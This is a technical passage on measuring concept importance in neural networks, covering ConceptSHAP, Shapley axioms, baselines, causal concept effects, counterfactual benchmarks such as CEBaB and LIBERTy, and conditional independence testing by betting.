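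To find the accuracy from the concepts alone, they first score how strongly each part of an input matches each concept. They then train a small extra network to turn these scores back into activations, which they feed to the rest of the original network. A completeness of 0 means that predictions from the concepts alone are no more accurate than guessing, and 1 means that they are as accurate as the full network's.

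The formula measures accuracy against the true labels, not the network's own predictions. Suppose the network is right on 90% of images, and predictions from the concepts alone are also right on 90%. Completeness is then 1, but if the errors fall on different images, the two sets of predictions disagree on 20% of images. Concepts can therefore have a completeness of 1 without fully explaining what the network does.

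ConceptSHAP divides completeness among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The analyst imagines adding the concepts one by one, records how much each raises the completeness when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For a set of m concepts, the share of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ |S|!(m − |S| − 1)!/m! · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)].

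The sum runs over every set S of the other concepts. The square brackets contain the gain from adding concept i to S, and the fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the concepts in which exactly those in S come before i.

The same rule can divide a logit among concepts. In the toy network, stripes raise the logit by 4 if they are added before the mane and by 0 if they are added after it. Each case occurs in half the orders, so the Shapley value of stripes is 2. The mane's value is also 2, and sky's is 0.1.

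Yeh and colleagues tried ConceptSHAP on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Four concepts together had a completeness of 0.97. To check the scores, they added phrases typical of each concept to the end of every test review and recorded the average prediction, which was 0.516 before the additions.

| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding phrases |
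|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Every concept moved the prediction in the expected direction, but in both the negative pair and the positive pair, the concept with the lower ConceptSHAP score had the larger effect. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may help with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses, which would raise concept 2's contribution to accuracy. ConceptSHAP therefore measures how much a concept helps the model predict the correct labels, which can differ from how much it changes the output.

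ConceptSHAP can also score concepts that the analyst chooses in advance, without an automatically extracted dictionary. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses it this way, taking the concept directions from TCAV's classifiers. The resulting scores describe a whole dataset rather than a single input.

Exact calculation becomes impractical for large dictionaries because the number of possible sets doubles with every extra concept. Yeh and colleagues also scored 53 concepts in a network that recognises animals, for which an exact calculation would need the completeness of about 9,000 trillion sets. Large dictionaries therefore require approximations. Li and colleagues apply Shapley values to segments of an image, and consider only the interactions between a segment and others that are nearby or similar in meaning. They acknowledge that approximations in general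 may slightly break the properties that make Shapley values attractive.

### Whether the Shapley axioms are desirable

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only way of sharing credit that satisfies a particular set of four axioms. This argument is a good one only if the analyst wants all four to hold.

**Efficiency** requires the shares to add up to the total. This suits an analyst who wants to account for all of a logit of 4.1. But people may read a share of 2 for stripes as a prediction that the logit would fall by 2 without them, when it wouldn't fall at all. The axiom can also fail in practice, as with the four ConceptSHAP scores for film reviews, which add up to 0.90 although the concepts' completeness was 0.97.

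**Symmetry** requires two concepts to get equal shares if they add the same amount to every set of other concepts. This is reasonable if nothing else distinguishes them, but less so if one causes the other. For example, a patient's age may affect bone density, and an analyst who wants to trace a prediction to its origin may prefer to credit age with the effect of both.

**Dummy** requires that a concept get a share of zero if it never adds anything. This is the easiest axiom to defend, since grass shouldn't get credit for a logit that doesn't depend on it. But ConceptSHAP applies the axiom to completeness, not to the logit. If grass appears only in photographs of zebras, the translator can learn to turn a high grass score into activations that represent stripes, which makes predictions from the concepts more accurate. Grass then gets a positive share even though its weight in the network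 is zero.

Yeh and colleagues' animal network may be an example. A concept that looked like grass had a high score for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which they attribute to these animals appearing in prairie. The score doesn't show whether the network uses the grass to recognise the animals or the grass only helps the translator predict the label.

**Additivity** requires that when outputs are added together, a concept's share of the total equals the sum of its shares of each output. If stripes contribute 2 points to the zebra logit and 0.5 to the horse logit, they must contribute 1.5 to the gap between the two logits. Yeh and colleagues use this axiom to show that the average of a concept's scores for separate classes, weighted by class size, equals its overall score. Additivity mostly makes the arithmetic convenient, and it doesn't carry over to probabilities because they aren't sums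 of logits.

### When two concepts do the same job

The toy network has now produced two different rankings, although every calculation is correct.

| Score | Stripes | Mane | Sky | Grass | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Does a small change in the concept matter, given how much is present? |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | How far would the logit fall without this concept? |
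| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | How much does the concept add on average, over all orders of arrival? |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | How much does it add as all the concepts grow together? |
| Adding it alone | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | How much would it add with no other concept present? |
| Total Sobol index | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0 | How much of the logit's variation remains if only this concept varies? |

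The first two scores in the table rank sky first, while the other four rank stripes and mane joint first and sky third. The rankings differ because stripes and mane are redundant, meaning that the logit depends on at least one of them being present but not on which one.

Redundancy can mislead an auditor. Suppose that instead of stripes and mane, a network that reads X-rays used two shortcuts, a hospital's logo and the type of scanner, and that either alone was enough to raise the logit. Leave-one-out would give both a score of zero, and the auditor might conclude that the network relied on neither. If an engineer then deleted both as unimportant, the logit would fall by 4 points.

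Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, argue that contribution and redundancy are separate and that Shapley values measure only contribution. A feature can get a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are known. To detect redundancy, they take the minimum of a feature's contributions over all orders instead of the average. In the toy network, the minimum is 0 for both stripes and mane, which correctly indicates that either can be dropped, though not both together.

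This approach assumes that a concept which adds nothing to one set will also add nothing to any larger set, but an example from Yeh and colleagues shows how that can fail. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present and 0 otherwise, and each concept appears independently in half the inputs. Anyone who knows all the concepts but one can only guess the output. Every set therefore has a completeness of 0 except the full set, which has a completeness of 1.

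Here leave-one-out gives every concept a score of 1, while adding a concept alone gives it 0, the reverse of the stripes and mane example. ConceptSHAP divides the credit equally, so with ten concepts each gets 0.1. The MinShap score would be 0 for every concept, even though all of them are needed. Zheng and Raskutti expect their assumption to hold approximately for sparse autoencoders, whose elements are meant to combine by addition, but not where elements interact strongly.

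Real concepts can also depend on one another in this way. Li and colleagues give the example of a guitar's strings, which are important to a classifier only if the guitar's body is also visible, because otherwise the instrument might be a violin.

One remedy is to score pairs of concepts as well as individual ones. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* describes several extensions of Shapley values that do this. One of them, the Shapley–Taylor index, would give stripes 4 points, the mane 4 points and the pair −4. With sky's 0.1, the total is still 4.1, and the negative score shows the redundancy. However, a dictionary of 100 concepts has 4,950 pairs to score.

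Integrated gradients and Shapley values match in the toy network but can disagree elsewhere. If the logit were stripes² × mane, with both coefficients at 1, Shapley values would give each concept half a point. Integrated gradients would give stripes two-thirds and the mane one-third, because the logit responds more steeply to stripes along the path.

### Choosing the baseline

Every share is measured against some alternative, and changing the alternative can change the share. Suppose the analyst explains the toy photograph with integrated gradients but uses a photograph of a horse as the baseline, with a mane of 1, no stripes and the same sky and grass. The zebra logit for the horse is also 4.1, so there is no difference to divide among the concepts. Every concept gets zero, including stripes, which contribute 2 points when the baseline is an empty picture.

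Fel and colleagues' *Holistic Approach* uses a baseline of zero for both occlusion and integrated gradients. CRAFT's baseline is also zero, because its masks can only shrink a coefficient towards zero. But the meaning of zero depends on the dictionary. With non-negative factorisation, a coefficient of zero means the concept is absent. With principal components, analysts usually subtract the average activations first, so zero means an average amount of the concept.

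Setting all the coefficients to zero can also produce activations that no real photograph would. The network wasn't trained on such activations, so the logit it gives them may have little to do with the absence of the concepts. The same problem arises when analysts cover part of an image with a plain colour. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that many such colours aren't neutral and can bias the predictions.

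An alternative is to take the replacement values from other images. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, do this with a network that they modify so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis in one layer. To score a concept, they shuffle its values among the test images, so that each image gets the value from another. They then compare the network's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the true labels, before and after:

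importance = loss after shuffling / original loss.

A ratio of 1 means the concept made no difference. The ratio can cover all classes together or one class at a time. In a network that recognises places, "airplane" had a much higher ratio for airfields than the other concepts did, but its ratio for bedrooms was close to 1.

Shuffling can reveal an effect that leave-one-out misses. Suppose the toy network processes a mixture of zebras, which have stripes and manes, and frogs, which have neither. A zebra that loses its stripes in the shuffle still has its mane, so its zebra logit doesn't change. But giving a frog stripes raises its zebra logit by 4, which increases the loss. Stripes therefore get a ratio above 1, although removing them from a zebra has no effect.

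The ratio is hard to compare between networks or classes because it depends on the original loss. An increase of 0.1 in loss gives a ratio of 2 if the original loss was 0.1, but only 1.1 if it was 1.

The ratio also describes the modified network, not the original one. The two are similarly accurate. In one network with 18 layers, accuracy changed from 54.5% to 53.9% after a single extra round of training. But the modification, called whitening, also makes the axes uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict for concepts that naturally occur together, such as airplanes and sky. If two concepts always appeared together, uncorrelated axes couldn't represent both faithfully.

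### How shares depend on the other concepts in the set

A concept's share can change when the analyst adds, splits or removes another concept, even if the network stays the same. Suppose a new dictionary splits the toy network's stripes into thick and thin ones, each with a coefficient of 0.5. Shapley values and integrated gradients both then give 1 point to thick stripes, 1 to thin stripes and 2 to the mane. The mane, which had tied with stripes for first place, now ranks first alone.

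Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Yeh and colleagues extracted 70 concepts from their animal network and found that some pointed in almost the same direction. They removed one from each such pair before calculating ConceptSHAP, which left 53. If they had kept the duplicates, each pair would have split its credit roughly equally, and both concepts could have ranked below a less important one that had no duplicate.

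Missing concepts can make an even larger difference. Suppose the dictionary contains stripes, sky and grass but no mane. If the analyst feeds only the reconstructed activations to g, the mane drops out of the calculation, and every score that divides the logit among the concepts gives stripes the full 4 points. Some analysts instead add back the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct and hold it fixed, so the mane is always present and stripes get 0. The score for stripes can be 4, 2 or 0 depending on how the analyst treats the mane.

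For this reason, *FaCT* (2025) argues that a comparison of importance scores should use the same concepts from the same layer. Otherwise, differences between the dictionaries may look like differences between the scores. It also warns that scores designed for a few concepts from one class may not work well for large dictionaries that all classes share. One obstacle is the amount of computation. The Sobol index needs an extra batch of runs for each concept. With the 32 random settings that Fel and colleagues use, 25 concepts require about 800 runs of g per image, and a dictionary of 10,000 would require more than 300,000.

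Grobrügge and colleagues give the missing part its own share of the output. Their method assigns each concept a group of directions and puts everything outside those groups into a remainder. The concepts' shares and the remainder add up exactly to the logit. They call the proportion of the logit that the concepts account for "completeness", and it was 0.66 in one of their examples. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' completeness, this figure comes from the network's own weights and doesn't require a translator. The method works only at layers followed solely by linear operations, so it can't divide a logit like the toy network's, where stripes and mane overlap.

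## Importance as the causal effect of changing the input

TCAV, Sobol indices and Shapley values work on a network's activations or on concept coefficients. An analyst can instead change the input, for example by painting out a zebra's stripes, then rerun the whole network and record how the output changes. This doesn't require access to the activations, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

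In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) define the causal concept effect of a concept C as

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

Here f(x) is the network's output, usually the probability of a class, and E is the average over many inputs. do(C = 1) means making the concept present, regardless of what would otherwise determine it, and do(C = 0) means making it absent. Anything that depends on the concept changes with it, and everything else stays the same. If stripes have an effect of 0.3 on "zebra", making stripes present rather than absent raises the probability of "zebra" by 0.3 on average.

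Opposite effects on different inputs can cancel out when averaged. For example, in a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present, every concept has an average effect of zero, although changing any one of them always flips the output. Later studies therefore also measure the effect for each input separately.

### Confounding in observed differences

A simpler score is the average output for inputs that happen to have the concept minus the average for inputs that lack it. Suppose a network detects bicycles in street photographs and ignores cars. Its output is 0.9 when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there isn't.

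| Photographs | With a bicycle | Without a bicycle | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a car | 40 | 10 | (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.74 |
| 50 without a car | 10 | 40 | (10 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.26 |

The observed difference for cars is 0.48, but editing out every car would leave the outputs unchanged, so the causal effect is 0. This is an example of confounding. Cars and bicycles have a common cause, such as a busy street, so the observed difference for cars includes the effect of bicycles.

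Goyal and colleagues measured this error with pictures of red and green bars, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. They generated the pictures themselves, so they could switch a bar's colour, keep everything else fixed and calculate the exact effect. The last two columns of the table give estimates from two kinds of artificially generated pictures.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of colour | Observed difference | TCAV score | Two generated pictures | One real, one generated |
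|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the network ignores colour, but the observed difference is still about 0.2 because 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones. TCAV scores aren't on the same scale as the true effect, but a score of 0.76 is misleading for a colour that has no effect.

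### Changing the input versus moving the activations

Moving the activations along a concept's direction can change the output even when changing the concept in the input doesn't. Goyal and colleagues trained a network on images of bars, in which 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. Flipping the colour didn't change the output, but the TCAV score for colour was 1. They suggest that TCAV gave this misleading score because colour was correlated with orientation. If most red examples are horizontal, the CAV for "red" also points partly towards "horizontal", so moving the activations along it also changes the information about orientation, which the network does use. Ablation has the same weakness, because it too relies on an estimated direction.

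When Goyal and colleagues balanced the colours of the bars in their training data, TCAV gave colour no importance. But colour still had significant scores in Schrouff and colleagues' network, which was also trained on colour-balanced bars, so balancing the data may not be enough to prevent such scores.

The reverse can happen when no single direction represents the concept. Suppose one activation is 1 for dark stripes on a light coat, −1 for light stripes on a dark coat and 0 for a plain coat, and the zebra logit is the square of this activation. Painting out the stripes always lowers the logit from 1 to 0, but slightly increasing the activation raises the logit for dark stripes and lowers it for light ones. If both kinds are equally common, the average effect of this increase is zero and the TCAV score is 0.5, the value expected by chance. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues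 (2026) warn that linear methods, including their own, can miss concepts that a network encodes nonlinearly.

### How analysts make counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual input is the input as it would have been if the concept had been different. For example, an analyst testing whether a network that recognises doctors relies on their sex would ideally replace a male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Analysts can only approximate this, and their approximations often change other features of the input too.

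People can edit the input by hand, by rewriting a text or retouching a picture. They may change more than the intended concept. For example, someone who changes "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" may also make the rest of the review less cheerful. An edit can also change too little. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) point out that a classifier could probably still tell which politician an article is about after somebody deletes the name.

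Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to add or remove a concept in pictures. This network compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from the code and a concept label. In one version of the method, they generated two pictures from the same random code, one with the concept and one without. In the other, they compressed a real picture, flipped the label and generated a new picture to compare with the original. For example, one network learned to recognise women from photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave one person with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman, and a generated version without glasses 0.40.

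A generator can learn the same correlations as the network it is meant to test, so it can add a car when the analyst asks only for a bicycle. On the images of bars, comparing two generated pictures gave estimates within 0.05 of the true effect, but comparing a real picture with a generated one gave estimates that were much too low whenever colour mattered. Blur and other errors in the generated picture also affect the second comparison.

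When the true effect is unknown, Goyal and colleagues recommend two checks. The estimated effect should be large when the concept is the class label itself and close to zero when it is a dummy concept assigned at random. Estimates can pass both checks and still be wrong, but failing either one suggests they are badly wrong.

**Structural causal models.** These models specify which variables cause which, with an equation for each variable. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) use neural networks as the equations and make a counterfactual in three steps:

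1. Infer the noise, meaning everything about this particular input that the listed causes don't explain.
2. Set the concept to its new value.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the concept, keeping the noise the same.

In Pawlowski and colleagues' experiments, the last step amounts to generating one image for the old value and one for the new, then adding the difference between them to the original. This preserves fine details that generators tend to blur. However, they assume that the causal model is complete and that no hidden factor influences two of its variables. If the model wrongly includes a causal link, the counterfactual will change something that should have stayed the same.

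Feder and colleagues judged in 2021 that generating counterfactual text was too hard in most cases. They instead changed the language model, training a second copy to "forget" one concept, such as the politician in a news article, while retaining related ones, such as the choice of adjectives. The concept's effect is the change in the classifier's output when the second copy replaces the original. This method can estimate the effect of removing a concept but not of replacing it with another, and the extra training may also change the model in other ways.

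Some networks first predict a list of concepts and then use only that list to predict the class. In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024) calculate causal concept effects for such networks by overwriting a value in the list. In their example of a knee X-ray, changing "bone spurs" from present to absent leaves the predicted arthritis grade unchanged. This method measures how the predicted class depends on the predicted concept, but doesn't test whether removing bone spurs from the scan would change the prediction.

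### Early tests on restaurant reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a benchmark that uses human edits to test explanations of language models. They paid workers to change what each of 2,299 restaurant reviews said about the food, service, ambience or noise, which produced 15,089 texts including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the chosen aspect had its intended value. The labels don't cover tone or style, which the editors may also have changed.

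Changing the food in a review from bad to good raised the star rating by 1.84 on average when people rated the reviews, and by 1.90 when a classifier based on the language model BERT rated them. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so the classifier relied on service more than people did.

Abraham and colleagues then tested how well six explanation methods, including TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM, could predict the change in the classifier's output after each edit. None was better overall than a naive baseline, though two had the best or joint-best result on at least one of the three error measures. The baseline finds another original review with the labels that the edited review should have, then subtracts the classifier's output for the review being explained from its output for the match. The comparison put TCAV and ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage because they don't take into account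 whether the edit makes an aspect better or worse.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) improved on these results by training a second network, the proxy, to imitate the classifier. The proxy receives the original review and a description of an edit, and learns to predict the classifier's output for the edited review. For the BERT classifier, the proxy's error was 0.63 when trained on matched reviews and 0.45 when trained on human edits, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. The test also used human edits from the same project, which may account for some of the extra improvement from training on them.

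A large language model can also write the edits. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) compares this with matching, which can be up to 1,000 times faster. On the restaurant reviews, the language model's edits gave better explanations than matching did.

### LIBERTy

*LIBERTy*, published in January 2026, challenges this result, arguing that tests against human edits measure how well a method imitates human editors. It replaces the human edits with counterfactuals from three structural causal models, whose equations the researchers wrote.

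Each causal model produces one dataset of texts that average over 300 words. The first contains interviews with nurses, which a language model uses to predict whether the nurse will experience verbal violence, physical violence or neither at work. The second contains posts from patients with migraine, sinusitis or influenza, and the third contains job applicants' personal statements, which the language model grades from 0 to 2. The test sets have 1,317, 932 and 998 pairs of original and counterfactual texts.

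A program draws concept values from the equations, and GPT-4o turns them into a text using a template and some personal details. For the counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write a new text with the same template and details. Random word choice is switched off. In one interview, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because gender influences department in the equations.

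Human reviewers rated the plausibility of the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 on average. They could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the job applications.

#### Which methods rank concepts correctly

*LIBERTy* scores methods on two metrics, error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance is the average of three measures of the gap between the predicted and actual changes in output, and a perfect score is 0. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes raises the output more. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if ties were rare.

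Judging estimates by the size of their errors can give a different result from judging them by their order. Suppose changing an applicant's experience raises the probability of the top grade by 0.30, and changing their education raises it by 0.20. Estimates of 3 and 1 are in the right order but have large errors, while estimates of 0.24 and 0.26 have small errors but are in the wrong order.

The table shows results for single texts, averaged over five language models, and for rankings of concepts across each whole dataset. The matching methods all search for similar texts that have the new concept value, but they measure similarity differently.

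| Method | Error distance, single texts | Order-faithfulness, single texts | Order-faithfulness, whole dataset (nurses / patients / applicants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.88 / 0.78 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.83 / 0.88 / 0.75 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.84 / 0.69 |
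| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.79 / 0.65 |
| Matching by a network without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.63 / 0.67 |
| Edits by the language model Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (patients only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | – / 0.62 / – |
| ConceptSHAP (three models) | – | – | 0.44 / 0.33 / 0.45 |

The best method compares texts using DeBERTa, a small language model trained on the same prediction task. One of the five models being explained was also a DeBERTa trained on this task, and the method's order-faithfulness for that model averaged 0.88. It was 0.70 for GPT-4o and only 0.52 for Llama-3.1 on the nurse interviews. The method's lead may therefore depend partly on how closely the model used to compare texts resembles the model being explained.

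Even a good ranking can miss the concept an auditor cares about. For GPT-4o on the job applications, work experience, education and race had the largest effects, but the best method's top three were education, work experience and age, which left out race.

ConceptSHAP scored below 0.5 on all three datasets, but it isn't designed to predict changes in the output. The whole-dataset scores are also imprecise, because with only seven or eight concepts per dataset, getting one more pair right raises a model's score by 0.04 or 0.05.

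According to *LIBERTy*, Gemini's edits do badly because they reflect the model's assumptions about how a change would affect the text, not the equations behind the data. The choice of prompt doesn't explain the gap. On the job applications, the prompt used in the main comparison scored 0.54 for the three models trained on the task and the best of the four prompts scored 0.58, while the best matching method averaged 0.79 for the same models. However, an edit that changes a nurse's gender but not her department may be a good estimate of the effect of gender alone. It counts as an error here because the reference effect includes the change of department.

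#### How sensitive the language models are

*LIBERTy* also measures each language model's sensitivity to each concept. For every counterfactual pair, it adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three possible answers, then averages these totals across pairs. The maximum score is 2. DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 were trained on each task, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only received instructions. The last column gives the effect on the correct answer under the equations. It is blank for patients because the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the disease.

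| Concept | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Effect in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurses:** race | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gender | 1.19 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Age | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Seniority | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Department | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Licence | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
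| Years as a nurse | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| **Patients:** dizziness | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Facial pain | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.64 | – |
| Fever | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.50 | – |
| Weakness | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.22 | – |
| Headache | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Nasal congestion | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.68 | – |
| Sensitivity to light | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.88 | – |
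| **Applicants:** race | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Age | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Education | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Volunteering | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Work experience | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
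| Certificates | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

*LIBERTy* concludes that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic concepts, and suggests that their developers trained them to be. The table supports this only in part. GPT-4o was less sensitive than the three trained models to gender and age, but in the nurse interviews it was the most sensitive of all five models to race. Llama-3.1 was about equally insensitive to every concept there, including department, so its results don't suggest special treatment of demographics.

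These figures don't show that GPT-4o responded to race directly, because race influences department in the equations and GPT-4o was very sensitive to department. The model's instructions also listed race among the factors linked to workplace violence. In the job applications, some concept values did not appear in the text, which could make all five models look less sensitive than they are. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

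### Concepts that cannot change alone

Goyal and colleagues assume that an analyst can change one concept and leave all the others as they are. This makes little sense for age in a brain scan, which shows age through features such as the size of the brain and of its fluid-filled spaces, the ventricles. If all these features stay the same, the age shown in the scan cannot change.

One reply is to count these changes as part of the effect of age. In the causal model of brain scans built by Pawlowski and colleagues, changing a person's age also changes the volumes of the brain and ventricles, but changing the ventricles directly does not change age. Suppose a network's dementia logit is twice the volume of the ventricles, and 30 years of ageing adds one unit of volume. The effect of those 30 years on the logit is then 2 if the ventricles grow as they normally would, and 0 if the analyst holds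 their size fixed. An auditor who wants to know whether ageing raises a patient's score needs the first figure, while one who wants to know whether the network uses any sign of age other than the ventricles needs the second.

The first figure depends on the causal model being right, which is hard to check. A direct check would need two scans of the same person that differ only in age, but scans taken 30 years apart may also differ because of illness or a new scanner.

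The objection doesn't apply to every concept in a medical image. A ruler beside a mole can be removed from a photograph without changing the patient, so the ruler's effect on the model's output has a clear meaning.

For concepts such as age, analysts can also use only real inputs instead of counterfactual ones. Rane and colleagues do this with networks that estimate age or detect binge drinking from brain scans. They measure how much of a layer's variation each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome. This avoids impossible scans, but it does not measure how the output would change if the concept did.

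## Importance given the other concepts

Conditional importance measures how much information a concept gives about a network's output once the analyst knows the other concepts. Suppose a network that looks for signs of binge drinking in brain scans relies only on the person's sex. Income differs between men and women, so the network's logit will vary with income too. An analyst who scores the concepts separately will conclude that both matter. But income gives no further information about the logit once the analyst knows the person's sex.

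*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines both kinds of score by the error of the best possible prediction. A variable's marginal importance is how much the error falls when only that variable is available, and its conditional importance is how much the error falls when it is added to all the others. In the example, suppose sex explains 40% of the logit's variance and has a correlation of 0.5 with income. Income then explains 0.5² × 40% = 10% of the variance on its own, and none once the analyst knows the person's sex. Its Shapley value, which averages over both orders of adding the two variables, is 5%.

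The two scores can differ widely. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a simulation of credit scoring in which instalment debt had an information value of 0.68 on its own but added only 0.01 to the other variables. The age of a borrower's credit file had a value of 0.07 on its own but added 0.16 to the other variables. Its effect reverses depending on how much of their credit the borrower uses, so it largely cancels out unless the analyst accounts for credit use.

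Income seems to matter here for the same reason that cars seemed to matter to the bicycle detector. The remedy there was to edit the photographs, whereas conditional scores account for the other concepts statistically.

### Three hypotheses about a concept

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, address this question with a set of statistical tests. They measure the amount of concept j in an image as zⱼ, the product of the concept's direction and the image's activations. The directions come from vision-language models such as CLIP, which represent images and phrases in the same space, so an analyst can get a direction for "stripes" by typing the word.

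Each test tries to reject a null hypothesis, which states that the concept doesn't matter to the output ŷ for a chosen class.

| Null hypothesis | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global | ŷ ⊥ zⱼ | Across all images, the output is independent of the amount of concept j |
| Global conditional | ŷ ⊥ zⱼ given z₋ⱼ | The output is independent of concept j once the analyst knows the amounts of all the other listed concepts |
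| Local conditional | ŷ with S and j fixed has the same distribution as ŷ with S fixed | For one image, concept j makes no difference once the analyst fixes the concepts in a set S |

In their example, a network's output for "dog" may vary with the concept "stick", because dogs often appear with sticks. That variation would be enough to reject the global hypothesis. But "stick" may add no information about the output beyond what "tail" and "paws" give, in which case the global conditional hypothesis is true.

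The local test draws many sets of activations that contain the same amounts of the concepts in S as the image does. It feeds them to g, the part of the network that computes the logits, and records the outputs. It then repeats this with the amount of concept j also matched to the image. If the two sets of outputs have different distributions, concept j matters for that image.

These hypotheses differ from sensitivity even when g is linear. Teneggi and Sulam prove that the output can vary with a concept across images even if the classifier's weights are orthogonal to the concept's direction. A step along that direction then leaves the logit unchanged, but images with more of the concept also tend to have more of something the classifier uses.

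### Testing by betting

A classical test collects all the data and then calculates a p-value. Teneggi and Sulam use testing by betting, in which an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis, image by image. The gambler's wealth after round t is

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ · (1 + vₜκₜ),

where vₜ is the fraction staked and κₜ is the payoff, a number between −1 and 1.

Each round of the global conditional test starts with a real record, which contains the model's output for an image, the amount of concept j in the image and the amounts of the other concepts. A program makes a fake copy by replacing the amount of concept j with a random draw from the values it usually takes when the other concepts have those amounts. A scoring function learned from earlier rounds then rates both records, and the payoff depends on how much higher the real one scores. If concept j adds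 no information about the output beyond what the other concepts provide, the real and fake records are interchangeable and the average payoff is zero. Otherwise, the scoring function can learn to tell them apart, and the gambler's wealth tends to grow.

The test rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false rejection. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. In a fair game the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however long the game lasts, so the analyst can stop as soon as the wealth reaches the threshold.

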